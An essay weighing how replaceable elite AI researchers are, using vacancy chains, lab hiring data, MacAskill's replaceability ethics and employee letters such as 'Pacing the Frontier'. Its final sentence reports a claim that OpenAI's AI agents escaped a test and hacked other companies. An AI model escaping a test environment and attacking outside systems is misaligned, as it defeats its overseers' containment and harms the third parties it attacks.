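Some forecasts imply that no researcher will be hard to replace for much longer. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

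Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend in AI research taste into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability. This moved its median forecast for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste improves as quickly at a frontier lab as it does on their small tasks. Progress could slow if it comes to depend on truly new ideas, or if choosing problems proves much harder for AI than choosing experiments.

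The other forecast is that AI will first make the people who direct it more important. METR found something like this in late 2026. A researcher who used to supervise a few experiments can now direct many agents, so each decision, good or bad, affects more of the lab's work. Human discoveries may also open up new ideas for agents to find, a possibility that Cunningham and Shetty leave out of their model.

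AI can make a researcher easier to replace and more valuable at the same time. Take a star who is 20% better than the next-best candidate at each of five skills whose effects multiply. The star produces 25 units of progress a year and the other candidate 10. Now suppose that AI takes over four of the skills and does them equally well for both, and that both produce far more as a result:

| | Star | Next-best candidate | Star's replaceability | Loss without the star |
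|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 10 | 40% | 15 |
| AI does four of the five skills | 120 | 100 | 83% | 20 |
| AI does all five | 150 | 150 | 100% | 0 |

In the middle row, the star has become much more replaceable, but the lab would lose more by not having them. The loss disappears only when AI can also do the last skill, which would probably be choosing which problems to work on.

The evidence from 2026 puts frontier labs near the middle row. AI writes the code, runs the experiments and is getting better at choosing them, while people still make the most important decisions about training. How long this will last is very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But models that excel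 at well-defined tasks could take several more years to match the best researchers' judgement about what to try next.

If Todd's extrapolation is right, a graduate who starts learning to lead training runs in December 2026 will be ready about a year after AI can do the job. Labs could not train new people in time to replace today's elite researchers, whose own decisions would make much difference for only about another year. If automation takes until the mid-2030s, labs will have time to train several new generations of researchers, and the people who lead today's runs will become easier to replace with other people.

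## If a researcher turns the job down, who does the work?

Until AI can do an elite researcher's whole job, a lab that is turned down has to find someone else. That person usually already has a job, so hiring them leaves their old post vacant.

Suppose Ana would contribute 100 units of progress a year at a frontier lab, but she turns the job down and leaves AI. The lab hires its next-best candidate, Ben, who contributes 85. Ben previously contributed 60 at another AI company, which replaces him with Chloe, a newcomer to AI who contributes 50.

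| | If Ana accepts | If Ana leaves AI |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's post | Ana, 100 | Ben, 85 |
| Ben's old post | Ben, 60 | Chloe, 50 |
| Total for the field | 160 | 135 |

The lab loses 15 units. The field loses another 10, for a total of 25, because Chloe achieves less in Ben's old post than he did. In the formula for true impact, C is 100, N is 85 and E is 10.

Adding up what each move changes gives the same answer. The field loses Ana's 100 units, gains 25 because Ben does more at the lab than in his old job, and gains 50 because Chloe enters AI. This method works for a chain of any length. Ben's move helps the field only if it makes him more productive. If he would contribute 85 units in either job, the field would lose 50, the difference between Ana's contribution and Chloe's.

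### How the answer changes

| What happens after Ana declines | Loss to the lab | Loss to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Ben replaces Ana, and Chloe replaces Ben | 15 | 25 |
| The lab leaves the post empty | 100 | 100 |
| Ben replaces Ana, but nobody replaces Ben | 15 | 75 |
| Chloe leaves another AI job to replace Ben, and nobody takes over the 40 units she contributed there | 15 | 65 |
| Ana takes Ben's old job at a rival lab and contributes 75 | 15 | 0 |
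| A rival lab creates a new job for Ana, who contributes 75 | 15 | −50 (a gain) |

The lab loses 15 units in every case except when it leaves the post empty, while the effect on the field ranges from a loss of 75 units to a gain of 50.

The gap between Ana and Ben matters less than the rest of the chain. If Ben could contribute 95 at the lab instead of 85, the field's loss would fall from 25 to 15. If his old employer couldn't replace him, the loss would rise to 75.

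It also matters whether Chloe would have worked in AI anyway. If she would have, her move leaves another AI job open. The field would lose 65 units if nobody filled that job, but only 30 if someone from outside AI took it and contributed 35.

When Ana takes Ben's old job, her first lab loses 15 units and the rival gains 15. If the rival instead creates a job for her, the field gains 50 because Ana, Ben and Chloe all end up working in AI. That figure is probably too high, since the rival might otherwise have spent the money on someone else, and another researcher adds less at a lab that is short of compute.

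Ana can't know in advance which of these will happen. If there is an 80% chance that the lab hires Ben and Chloe replaces him, and a 20% chance that the lab hires nobody, the field's expected loss is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 units.

Hiring also takes time. If the lab needs six months to bring in Ben, it gets only 42.5 units from him in the first year and loses 57.5. Colleagues may do some of the missing work in the meantime. In an example from *Replaceability* (2012), a surgeon retires early and the other surgeons work somewhat more until the hospital hires a replacement. But researchers who cover this way might have to neglect their own projects.

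### Do employers fill the posts?

Economists call such a series of moves a vacancy chain. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues, 2025) found that American workplaces often report the same number of staff for years, even though people keep leaving. Replacements for people who quit made up 45% of all hiring, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Reviving an abandoned position costs much more than filling an existing one, so employers often prefer to replace people who leave, even when they have no reason to expand.

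In this account, a chain of vacancies starts when a growing company creates a job and hires someone from another employer. It ends when a job goes to someone who was unemployed or worked for a shrinking company.

*Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2019) reports that employers class 56% of vacancies as replacements for people who quit. If every chain began with a new job, the other 44% would each start one, and the average chain would have about 2.3 vacancies (1/0.44). Some chains start when a worker retires, so the true average is probably lower. Ana's example has two posts, so it is about as long as a typical chain, although nobody has measured the length of these chains in AI.

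These findings suggest that Ben's old employer would probably replace him. They are a worse guide to what the lab would do if Ana declined, because frontier labs are growing so fast. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, according to Zeki Data figures reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). A lab growing at that rate might hire Ben whether or not Ana accepts, like Jane Street in Kuhn's example, in which case her refusal would leave it with one fewer researcher.

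80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many jobs a field gains when one more person joins it, which is also roughly how many it loses when one person stays away:

| Type of work | Jobs gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of places, such as British barristers | About 0 |
| Work whose skills transfer easily to other industries, such as banking | Less than 0.5 |
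| Work that people strongly prefer to other jobs, such as charity work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| Highly specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill | Close to 1 |

These estimates are informed guesses based on supply and demand. They count jobs and ignore differences in ability. 80,000 Hours adds that the effect is slightly larger in a market with only a few employers, and frontier AI is such a market.

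Elite research seems closest to the highly specialised jobs. But a lab that left such a post empty could give the money and computing power to its other researchers, so it would probably lose less than the specialist's whole contribution.

### Three researchers who say no

The next table compares three people who each decline a lab job and leave AI. The units are invented, but the lab's losses are in line with the earlier estimates of how much better the person hired is than the next candidate.

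| | Contribution if they accept | Loss to the lab | Loss to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer hired in a large round | 10 | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| Experienced specialist | 100 | 15 (15%) | 25 (25%) |
| Elite researcher | 300 | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) |

The junior engineer's replacement contributes 9.5 units and comes from outside AI, so the chain ends there. Such people should be easy to find, because many capable graduates must be looking for work. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, reports that 12 large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, and early-stage start-ups about 76% fewer.

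But a lab that hires everyone who meets its standard may not replace the junior engineer. If there is a 20% chance that the post stays empty, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 units, almost five times the loss when the lab is sure to find a replacement. The chance of an empty post accounts for 2 of those 2.4 units.

The experienced specialist has the same numbers as Ana. She might be an engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. The field's loss depends on where her replacement works now. SignalFire (2025) names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main companies AI labs recruit from. If Ben came from a payments team at Stripe, frontier AI would lose nothing when he left, and the field's loss would be 15 units instead of 25.

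Ben might also come from a university. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that several professors joined Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the first seven months of 2026. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the knock-on effects were far more serious than most people realised. He expects most colleagues who join labs on academic leave to stay there. A professor's departure may not slow frontier AI this year, but it can leave fewer people to train the researchers labs will want to hire in five years.

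An elite researcher's replacement probably already has a good job at a rival lab, so moving makes them only slightly more productive. Suppose the elite researcher would have contributed 300 units, and the lab works down its list to someone who would contribute 180 and already contributes 165 at a rival. The rival promotes a deputy, whose contribution rises from 120 to 135, and a newcomer takes the deputy's old job and contributes 90. These moves add 15 + 15 + 90 = 120 units, so the field still loses 180, more than half of what the elite researcher would have contributed.

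These losses apply only if the elite researcher leaves AI. If the researcher contributes 290 units in a new role at another lab, the field loses almost nothing, and it may gain if the first lab finds a replacement. A refusal from an elite researcher can therefore affect the field less than a refusal from a specialist who goes to work on something else.

### One lab's loss is often a rival's gain

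Most of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 kept working on AI. According to Zeki figures reported by Nolan, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so three of DeepMind's closest competitors hired 60% of those who left. Others founded start-ups, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The share who stopped working on AI altogether must therefore be under 40%, and is probably much lower.

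In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was still hiring about two people for every one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios partly reflect growth. A company that has just doubled its staff has many new employees who are unlikely to leave yet, so Anthropic's high ratio doesn't prove that its staff are much more loyal.

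Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, and described this as a net loss of expertise. But DeepMind hires more people than it loses. If it hired two people for every departure, it would lose about 19 of these specialists per 100 departures and gain about 31 from the 200 hires, so the number of specialists would rise even if their share of the staff fell. DeepMind could still be worse off if the people who left were more experienced than those who joined.

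Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, so it probably missed some of the best-known departures.

An older and more widely quoted figure comes from SignalFire, which reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures predate Meta's hiring campaign of summer 2025, and SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update them.

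The ratios also don't show how many people moved. SignalFire points out that DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff who were ready for a change. If "eight times more likely" compares numbers of people, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an individual engineer at OpenAI would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic.

Staff turnover was lower than the ratios might suggest. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures depend on people keeping their LinkedIn profiles accurate.

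Fortune (2026) notes that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI don't compete for the same talent as the leading American labs. If a researcher turns down OpenAI, the replacement will therefore more often come from Google or Meta than from DeepSeek. The separation isn't complete, since ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind.

### How job moves spread knowledge

Besides his labour, Ben may bring knowledge of a training method that Ana's lab hasn't discovered. If the method is worth 10 units a year to the lab, and Ben's old employer keeps using it too, the lab's loss falls from 15 units to 5 and the field's loss from 25 to 15.

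Ana might also have brought knowledge. If she turns the lab down to stay at a rival, the lab doesn't gain her knowledge of the rival's methods. The net effect depends on whether she or Ben knows more that the lab could use.

Much of this is tacit knowledge, such as why earlier training runs failed. Companies seem to benefit from what new employees learned elsewhere. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace the moves of AI workers among about 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies were more productive when they hired from employers that had invested heavily in AI, even after controlling for the amount of labour. The benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology.

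Hiring from companies that had few layers of management and routinely ran rapid experiments raised productivity substantially, while hiring from other companies had little effect. Wang and colleagues think this is because people at the first kind of company learn a wider range of skills. If the same is true of frontier labs, a researcher from a small, experimental team may bring more useful knowledge than an equally talented one from a more rigid organisation.

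Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, measured how central each company was to the flow of AI staff between employers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. When a company's centrality rose by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and other differences. This could mean that well-connected companies learn more from their recruits, but companies with good prospects may also find it easier to attract people.

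Li and colleagues also found that the top tenth of companies received 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in an average year, 27% of the most central American companies lost that position, compared with under 10% in the network for other workers. A lab that attracts the most knowledgeable people today may not do so for long.

Both studies classify ordinary corporate jobs as AI work. The most central American companies in the network included Walmart and General Motors as well as Amazon and Alphabet. The studies are therefore better evidence that AI workers in general take knowledge with them when they move than they are of how much one frontier researcher brings.

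The old employer can also benefit from a move. In *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity*, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2011) found that job moves by research staff in Denmark were associated with more innovation at the old and new employers combined. The old employer gained when someone left for another innovative company, presumably because former colleagues stayed in touch. The peer-reviewed version, *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?*, reports the same pattern for patents.

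Frontier labs may gain less from such contacts because they try hard to keep their methods secret. But the Danish result is a reason to doubt that a move only transfers progress from one lab to another. An elite researcher who keeps changing labs could speed up the field more than one who stays at one, because several companies learn what the researcher knows.

### Capabilities posts and safety posts

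For a safety job, safety work and capabilities work need to be counted separately. Suppose the lab had offered Ana a safety job, with the same numbers as before. If Ben and Chloe would both be doing safety work, safety loses 25 units when Ana leaves the field. But if Ben's old job was in capabilities, Ana's refusal draws him into safety work, so safety loses only 15 units, and capabilities work loses 10 because Chloe is less productive than Ben was.

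Candidates for safety jobs may be more likely to share one another's aims. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B and displaces a less skilled candidate, who goes to Charity C and displaces someone who wasn't really qualified. All three charities end up with better staff, even though the developer was only slightly better than the runner-up.

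The same improvements are additional benefits in a safety chain, provided that the people who miss out on one safety job take another, but someone worried about AI would see them as additional harm in a capabilities chain.

A refusal may also have a larger effect on the number of people doing safety work. If most candidates care more about the work than the pay, a slightly higher salary won't attract many new ones. The field would then lose more than half a job for each person who stays away, by the reasoning 80,000 Hours applies to charities. The forum post adds that a machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity will probably find a job that might otherwise have stayed empty.

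Budgets could reverse this conclusion. A lab can expand its capabilities team because it expects better models to earn more, while the size of its safety team may depend more on what its leaders consider necessary. If the leaders have approved 20 safety posts and have plenty of good applicants, one refusal doesn't change the number of safety researchers. If they can find only 15 suitable people for those posts, a refusal leaves them with 14. Safety posts can therefore be easier or harder to fill than capabilities posts, depending on whether the lab is short of approved posts or suitable people.

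Someone who leaves capabilities work for safety work starts two chains of replacements. Suppose Ana turns down the capabilities job and joins a safety charity, where she contributes 70 units. The charity would otherwise have hired Dev, who would have contributed 55. If Dev takes another safety job that nobody else would have filled and contributes 40 there, safety work gains 70 − 55 + 40 = 55 units, while capabilities work loses 25. If Dev goes into capabilities work instead, safety work gains only 15 and capabilities work loses less than 25. The gains and losses shouldn't be added together, because a unit of safety work isn't necessarily worth the same as a unit of capabilities work.

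### What nobody has measured

No frontier lab has published how often it leaves a post empty after a candidate turns it down, or how long it takes to find someone else, though labs could calculate both from their hiring records. They could also report whether the replacement came from a rival lab, a university or another industry, which would show much more about what the field loses than a comparison of the two candidates' abilities.

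Nobody has measured the elasticities of supply and demand for frontier researchers. Estimates can differ enormously even for professions that economists have studied closely. 80,000 Hours cites one study that put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and another that put it at about 0.1. If demand had an elasticity of 1, the formula e_d / (e_s + e_d) would imply that one person's refusal reduces employment by 0.2 to 0.4 of a job under the higher estimates and 0.9 under the lower one. Nurses are far more numerous than elite AI researchers and do much more standardised work, so a reliable estimate for AI researchers would be even harder to obtain.

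Zeki's figures show which competitors hired DeepMind's former staff, but not how many former staff left AI. No one has counted how many people decline a frontier lab's offer and then do something else entirely. The value of the tacit knowledge that one researcher takes to a new lab is also unknown. No public figures show how many qualified people apply for safety posts, or how many runners-up go into capabilities work.

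A candidate can find out some of this for a particular job by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Recruiters have a reason to make candidates feel indispensable, so specific questions are likely to be more useful than general ones. The candidate could ask whether the post existed before the lab approached them, whether anyone else has reached the final round, and what happened the last time someone turned down a similar offer.

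## Does "someone else would do it" justify taking the job?

Suppose a candidate asks those questions and learns that the runner-up is just as good. Even if the candidate thinks the work makes a catastrophe more likely, they might feel free to accept, since the lab will do the same work either way. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has made a careful version of this argument, though not for AI.

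### The best case for accepting

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends earning to give, even in some jobs that cause harm. One of his examples is Sophie, a graduate who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company's carbon emissions slightly harm everyone in the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many people want the job, so if Sophie declines, another engineer will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon as before.
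2. Nobody is therefore worse off because she accepts.
3. She will give much of her salary to good charities, which the other engineer probably wouldn't do, so some people will be better off.
4. If the people most at risk from climate change understood all this, they would ask her to take the job.

A surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five others makes that patient much worse off. MacAskill thinks Sophie is less like the surgeon than like Jim, a character in a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway. Williams used the story to criticise utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences, but he agreed that Jim should probably kill the one person.

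Taking some jobs changes who gets hurt, as when a trader who speculates on wheat harms different people from those her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill thinks taking such a job can still be right if she doesn't intend the harm and either causes less of it than her replacement would, or does far more good with her donations than she does harm. Doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough. He doubts, for example, that it would be right to bomb a factory if this killed 100 civilians and saved 101.

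The risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everyone, as climate change does, so a lab researcher is more like Sophie than like the trader. If the researcher would speed up AI no more than the runner-up would, accepting the job doesn't increase anyone's risk. The researcher can also do a lot of good with the salary. Before tax, half of the $250 million that Matt Deitke reportedly accepted would pay 100 researchers at non-profits $250,000 a year for five years.

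But MacAskill's argument doesn't support everyone who says someone else would take the job. A researcher who keeps the money and does nothing else to reduce the risk can claim only that nobody is worse off. MacAskill also asks only which career does the most for others, not what a person is obliged to do. And he doesn't defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

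A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog questions whether donations can make up for the harm. It cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone involved in packaging mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. His claim is about a whole industry, while MacAskill is interested in what one more person adds. It is still a useful warning for AI, because no donation could make up for human extinction.

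### Would the runner-up do as much harm?

The argument works only if the next candidate would do about as much harm, which is doubtful when the person taking the job is an elite researcher. 80,000 Hours' guide to frontier labs points out that a job offer is a reason to think the person would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, the better researcher would do more harm.

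A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that an ordinary hire adds little harm. Someone who gets one of ten offers from a large pool is probably 86% to 95% replaceable within the lab, so a modest amount of good could outweigh the harm they add. This reply is much weaker for an elite researcher. In the earlier comparison of three people who decline a job, the junior engineer's refusal reduced the field's progress by 0.5 units and the elite researcher's reduced it by 180. If harm is proportional to progress, the elite researcher has to do 360 times as much good as the junior engineer to make up for accepting.

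80,000 Hours also argues that high pay and rapid hiring suggest labs are short of talent, but pay is weak evidence of this because a 0.25% edge could justify an extra $100 million a year at a large lab. Labs may also be overpaying. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that companies' hiring partly reflects a "myth of lone genius" that overlooks how much scientists depend on one another. If they are right, famous recruits are easier to replace than their pay suggests.

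Rapid hiring is better evidence that someone who takes the job adds to the lab's staff instead of displacing another candidate, because a fast-growing lab may want the runner-up as well as the first choice. But most of the people labs hire are not elite researchers.

80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It is hard to model, since the same refusal could reduce the field's progress by 75 units or increase it by 50, depending on who moves where. But ignoring replaceability means assuming that nobody else would do any of the work, which for the junior engineer would overstate the harm by a factor of 20.

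A worried researcher might also plan to do the job less harmfully than the runner-up would. MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. An elite researcher would find it hard to copy him, because labs pay such people to make research faster and would probably notice if they didn't. A researcher who did poor work would also lose the influence and salary meant to make the job worthwhile.

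The researcher's good intentions may not last, either. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change a person's views for bad reasons and that high pay makes it hard to leave. MacAskill suggests making a public promise to donate, or even a legally binding one. Such a promise could protect the donations, but it wouldn't ensure that the researcher speaks up or resigns when the lab does something dangerous.

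### Is it wrong to do harm that would happen anyway?

80,000 Hours' remaining objection is that there is a strong common-sense moral case for people not to do work they believe is harmful, even if the runner-up would do exactly the same work.

Williams imagines a man named George who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, someone else will do the work with much more enthusiasm. Williams argues that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the job conflicts with his deepest commitments.

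MacAskill accepts this for George but thinks many people are in a different position. Some have no deep objection to the industry they might join. Others have objections that rest on a mistake. If someone hates oil companies only because they care about the climate, and working for one would let them do more for the climate, refusing would go against that concern. MacAskill points to Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but used the money to support Karl Marx's research. He thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing the job.

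Engels's example applies better to a lab's accountant than to its best researcher. His work for one firm probably did little to strengthen capitalism as a whole, whereas a researcher who leads the training of a frontier model is directly building something they think could cause a catastrophe.

It also matters how bad the work is. Someone who thinks labs have a one in ten chance of causing human extinction could reasonably put capabilities work in MacAskill's reprehensible category, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million probably wouldn't. Unlike a hit man, researchers don't intend the harm, which is a real moral difference. But most people would still object to a company that knowingly took a one in ten risk of killing everyone.

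*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, says it is reasonable to feel bad about working for a company building such a risky technology, even in a role that makes it safer.

### Scarce for safety work but not for capabilities work?

Many lab jobs involve both capabilities work and safety work. People who take them sometimes say that their capabilities work does little harm because someone else would do it, and that their safety work does a lot of good. They need to explain why someone else wouldn't do the safety work too.

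Suppose that a job produces S units of benefit from safety work and K units of harm from capabilities work, measured on the same scale. If r_S and r_K are the person's replaceability in each kind of work, the net effect of taking the job is:

S × (1 − r_S) − K × (1 − r_K)

If replaceability is the same for both, this becomes (1 − r) × (S − K). Replaceability then makes the net effect smaller, but it can't turn a harmful job into a beneficial one. With S = 20 and K = 80, the results are:

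| Replaceability in capabilities work | Replaceability in safety work | Net effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −60 |
| 90% | 90% | −6 |
| 90% | 50% | +2 |
| 40% | 40% | −36 |
| 40% | 0% | −28 |

The job does more good than harm only in the third row, where the person is much easier to replace in capabilities work than in safety work. The last row is closer to an elite researcher's position. Even if nobody else would do any of the safety work, the person is too hard to replace in capabilities work for the job to do more good than harm.

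The two labour markets could be this different. 80,000 Hours says safety roles can be very hard to fill because they need a lot of skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a thorough understanding of the risks. But *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that many more people want to join labs' safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. Both could be true if most applicants lack the necessary experience, but neither source gives numbers.

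Elite capabilities researchers have less reason than most people to rely on this difference. Several labs compete to hire them by name, which is good evidence that they are hard to replace in capabilities work, but they may have no comparable evidence for safety work.

The claim is more convincing when the two candidates differ in their values instead of their skills. If the runner-up would train models just as well but never object to a dangerous release, the lab can replace the first candidate's technical work but not their objections. How often this happens depends on the lab. Anthropic interviews every candidate about culture, so the runner-up there may well worry about the same risks. Objecting also has to influence the lab's decisions, and many safety-focused employees left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders.

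Critics of labs who think one more researcher matters in capabilities work but not in safety work also have to explain the difference. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that labs use much of their safety research to improve their products, so S is small however scarce the researcher is. This position is consistent, but people disagree about whether S is small. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, even when it also speeds up AI.

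### Researchers who think the work does good

For someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, being hard to replace is a reason to take the job. If the elite researcher's refusal deprives the field of 180 units of progress, it may also delay new medicines. A researcher who was easy to replace would have a reason to look for something more useful to do.

Other people think AI is dangerous but want a particular lab to lead. 80,000 Hours says a responsible company could set safety standards, use its models for safety research and warn others about dangers. It thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling its models responsibly influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can do much of this better if it is at the frontier, so its capabilities researchers might reduce risk indirectly.

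For these people, the effect on each lab matters as well as the effect on the field. If a researcher moves from a careless lab to a careful one, AI as a whole may advance just as fast, but the careful lab is more likely to be ahead. This argument can't justify working at every lab, though, because they can't all be the one that ought to be ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that humanity is handling advanced AI about as badly as possible. He puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless, and he thinks Anthropic is managing to compete while prioritizing safety. But he has a large personal stake in the company because he is married to its president, who owns shares.

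80,000 Hours also says that slowing research could backfire. If researchers make less progress while the world keeps building more computers, a later breakthrough could spread to far more hardware at once, leaving people less time to adapt. This is less of a worry if companies buy chips because AI is improving, since they would then buy fewer if progress slowed.

80,000 Hours thinks a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions, is to avoid work that mainly speeds up the development of powerful AI while nobody knows how to make it safe. Whether that work is harmful is a separate question from whether someone else would do it.

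### What if many people refuse?

"Someone else would do it" may be true for each person and false for all of them together. Suppose that 100 equally good people can do a certain kind of research and that labs have 60 posts for them:

| People who refuse | People still available | Empty posts | Effect of one more refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 39 | 61 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | One more empty post |
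| 60 | 40 | 20 | One more empty post |

The first 40 people to refuse make no difference on their own, but each refusal after that leaves the labs with one fewer researcher. If all 100 people think refusing is pointless, nobody refuses, and each appears to have been right.

Nobody knows in advance how many others will refuse. If there is a 10% chance that at least 40 others will, one more refusal leaves the labs with 0.1 fewer researchers on average. MacAskill accepts a similar limit on his own advice, which works only because few people follow it. If everyone became a donor, charities would still need workers.

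The number of qualified people may be small enough for a joint refusal to matter. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and says that losing staff could be fatal to a lab. The estimate was one person's impression, and the number has since grown. *Activism by the AI Community*, which reviewed six years of campaigns by people in AI, concluded that their successes depended on a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent.

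This bargaining power may not last. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers at leading AI companies are among the most powerful people in the world but are working to make themselves obsolete. Once AI can do their jobs, a lab could carry on even if they all refused.

### OpenAI's staff letter in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of its 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was chief executive again by the next Friday (Hetzner, 2023).

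This is good evidence that staff can have great power when they act together. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of them, but not 97% of them at once. Noam Brown, who signed the letter, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, returned (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). But the board was also under pressure from investors, who were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it wouldn't object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

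The letter is much weaker evidence that researchers could slow AI down, because the signatories were threatening to do the same work somewhere else. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them, according to Gulf News. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. If everyone had moved to Microsoft, the field might have lost a few months to the disruption, but it would have kept nearly all of the people.

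Signing was also in the employees' financial interest. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as almost certain to fail without Altman. A former employee later described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. People who refuse on moral grounds to build AI would usually have to give up money, so a similar letter might get far fewer signatures from them.

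### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, people worried about the speed of AI progress asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed it by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

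Some of the signatories would be very hard to replace. The first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, as well as Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. By signing, they showed that senior people at rival companies could cooperate.

But signing the letter didn't commit anyone to stop working, although Jacob Coxon signed it and then resigned from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

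The signatories were also a small minority. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn for the companies' staff numbers. By his count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% across the three companies.

These percentages could be misleading in either direction. The share was higher among the best-known researchers, and some people who agreed with the letter may not have wanted to sign it. But its cautious wording allowed people who saw no need for a slowdown to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the letter for understating the danger. A pledge to stop work would probably have attracted far fewer signatures.

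Many of the signatories thought acting alone would be useless. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. But Altman said OpenAI had paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test and hacked other companies, so a lab can stop by itself, at least briefly.

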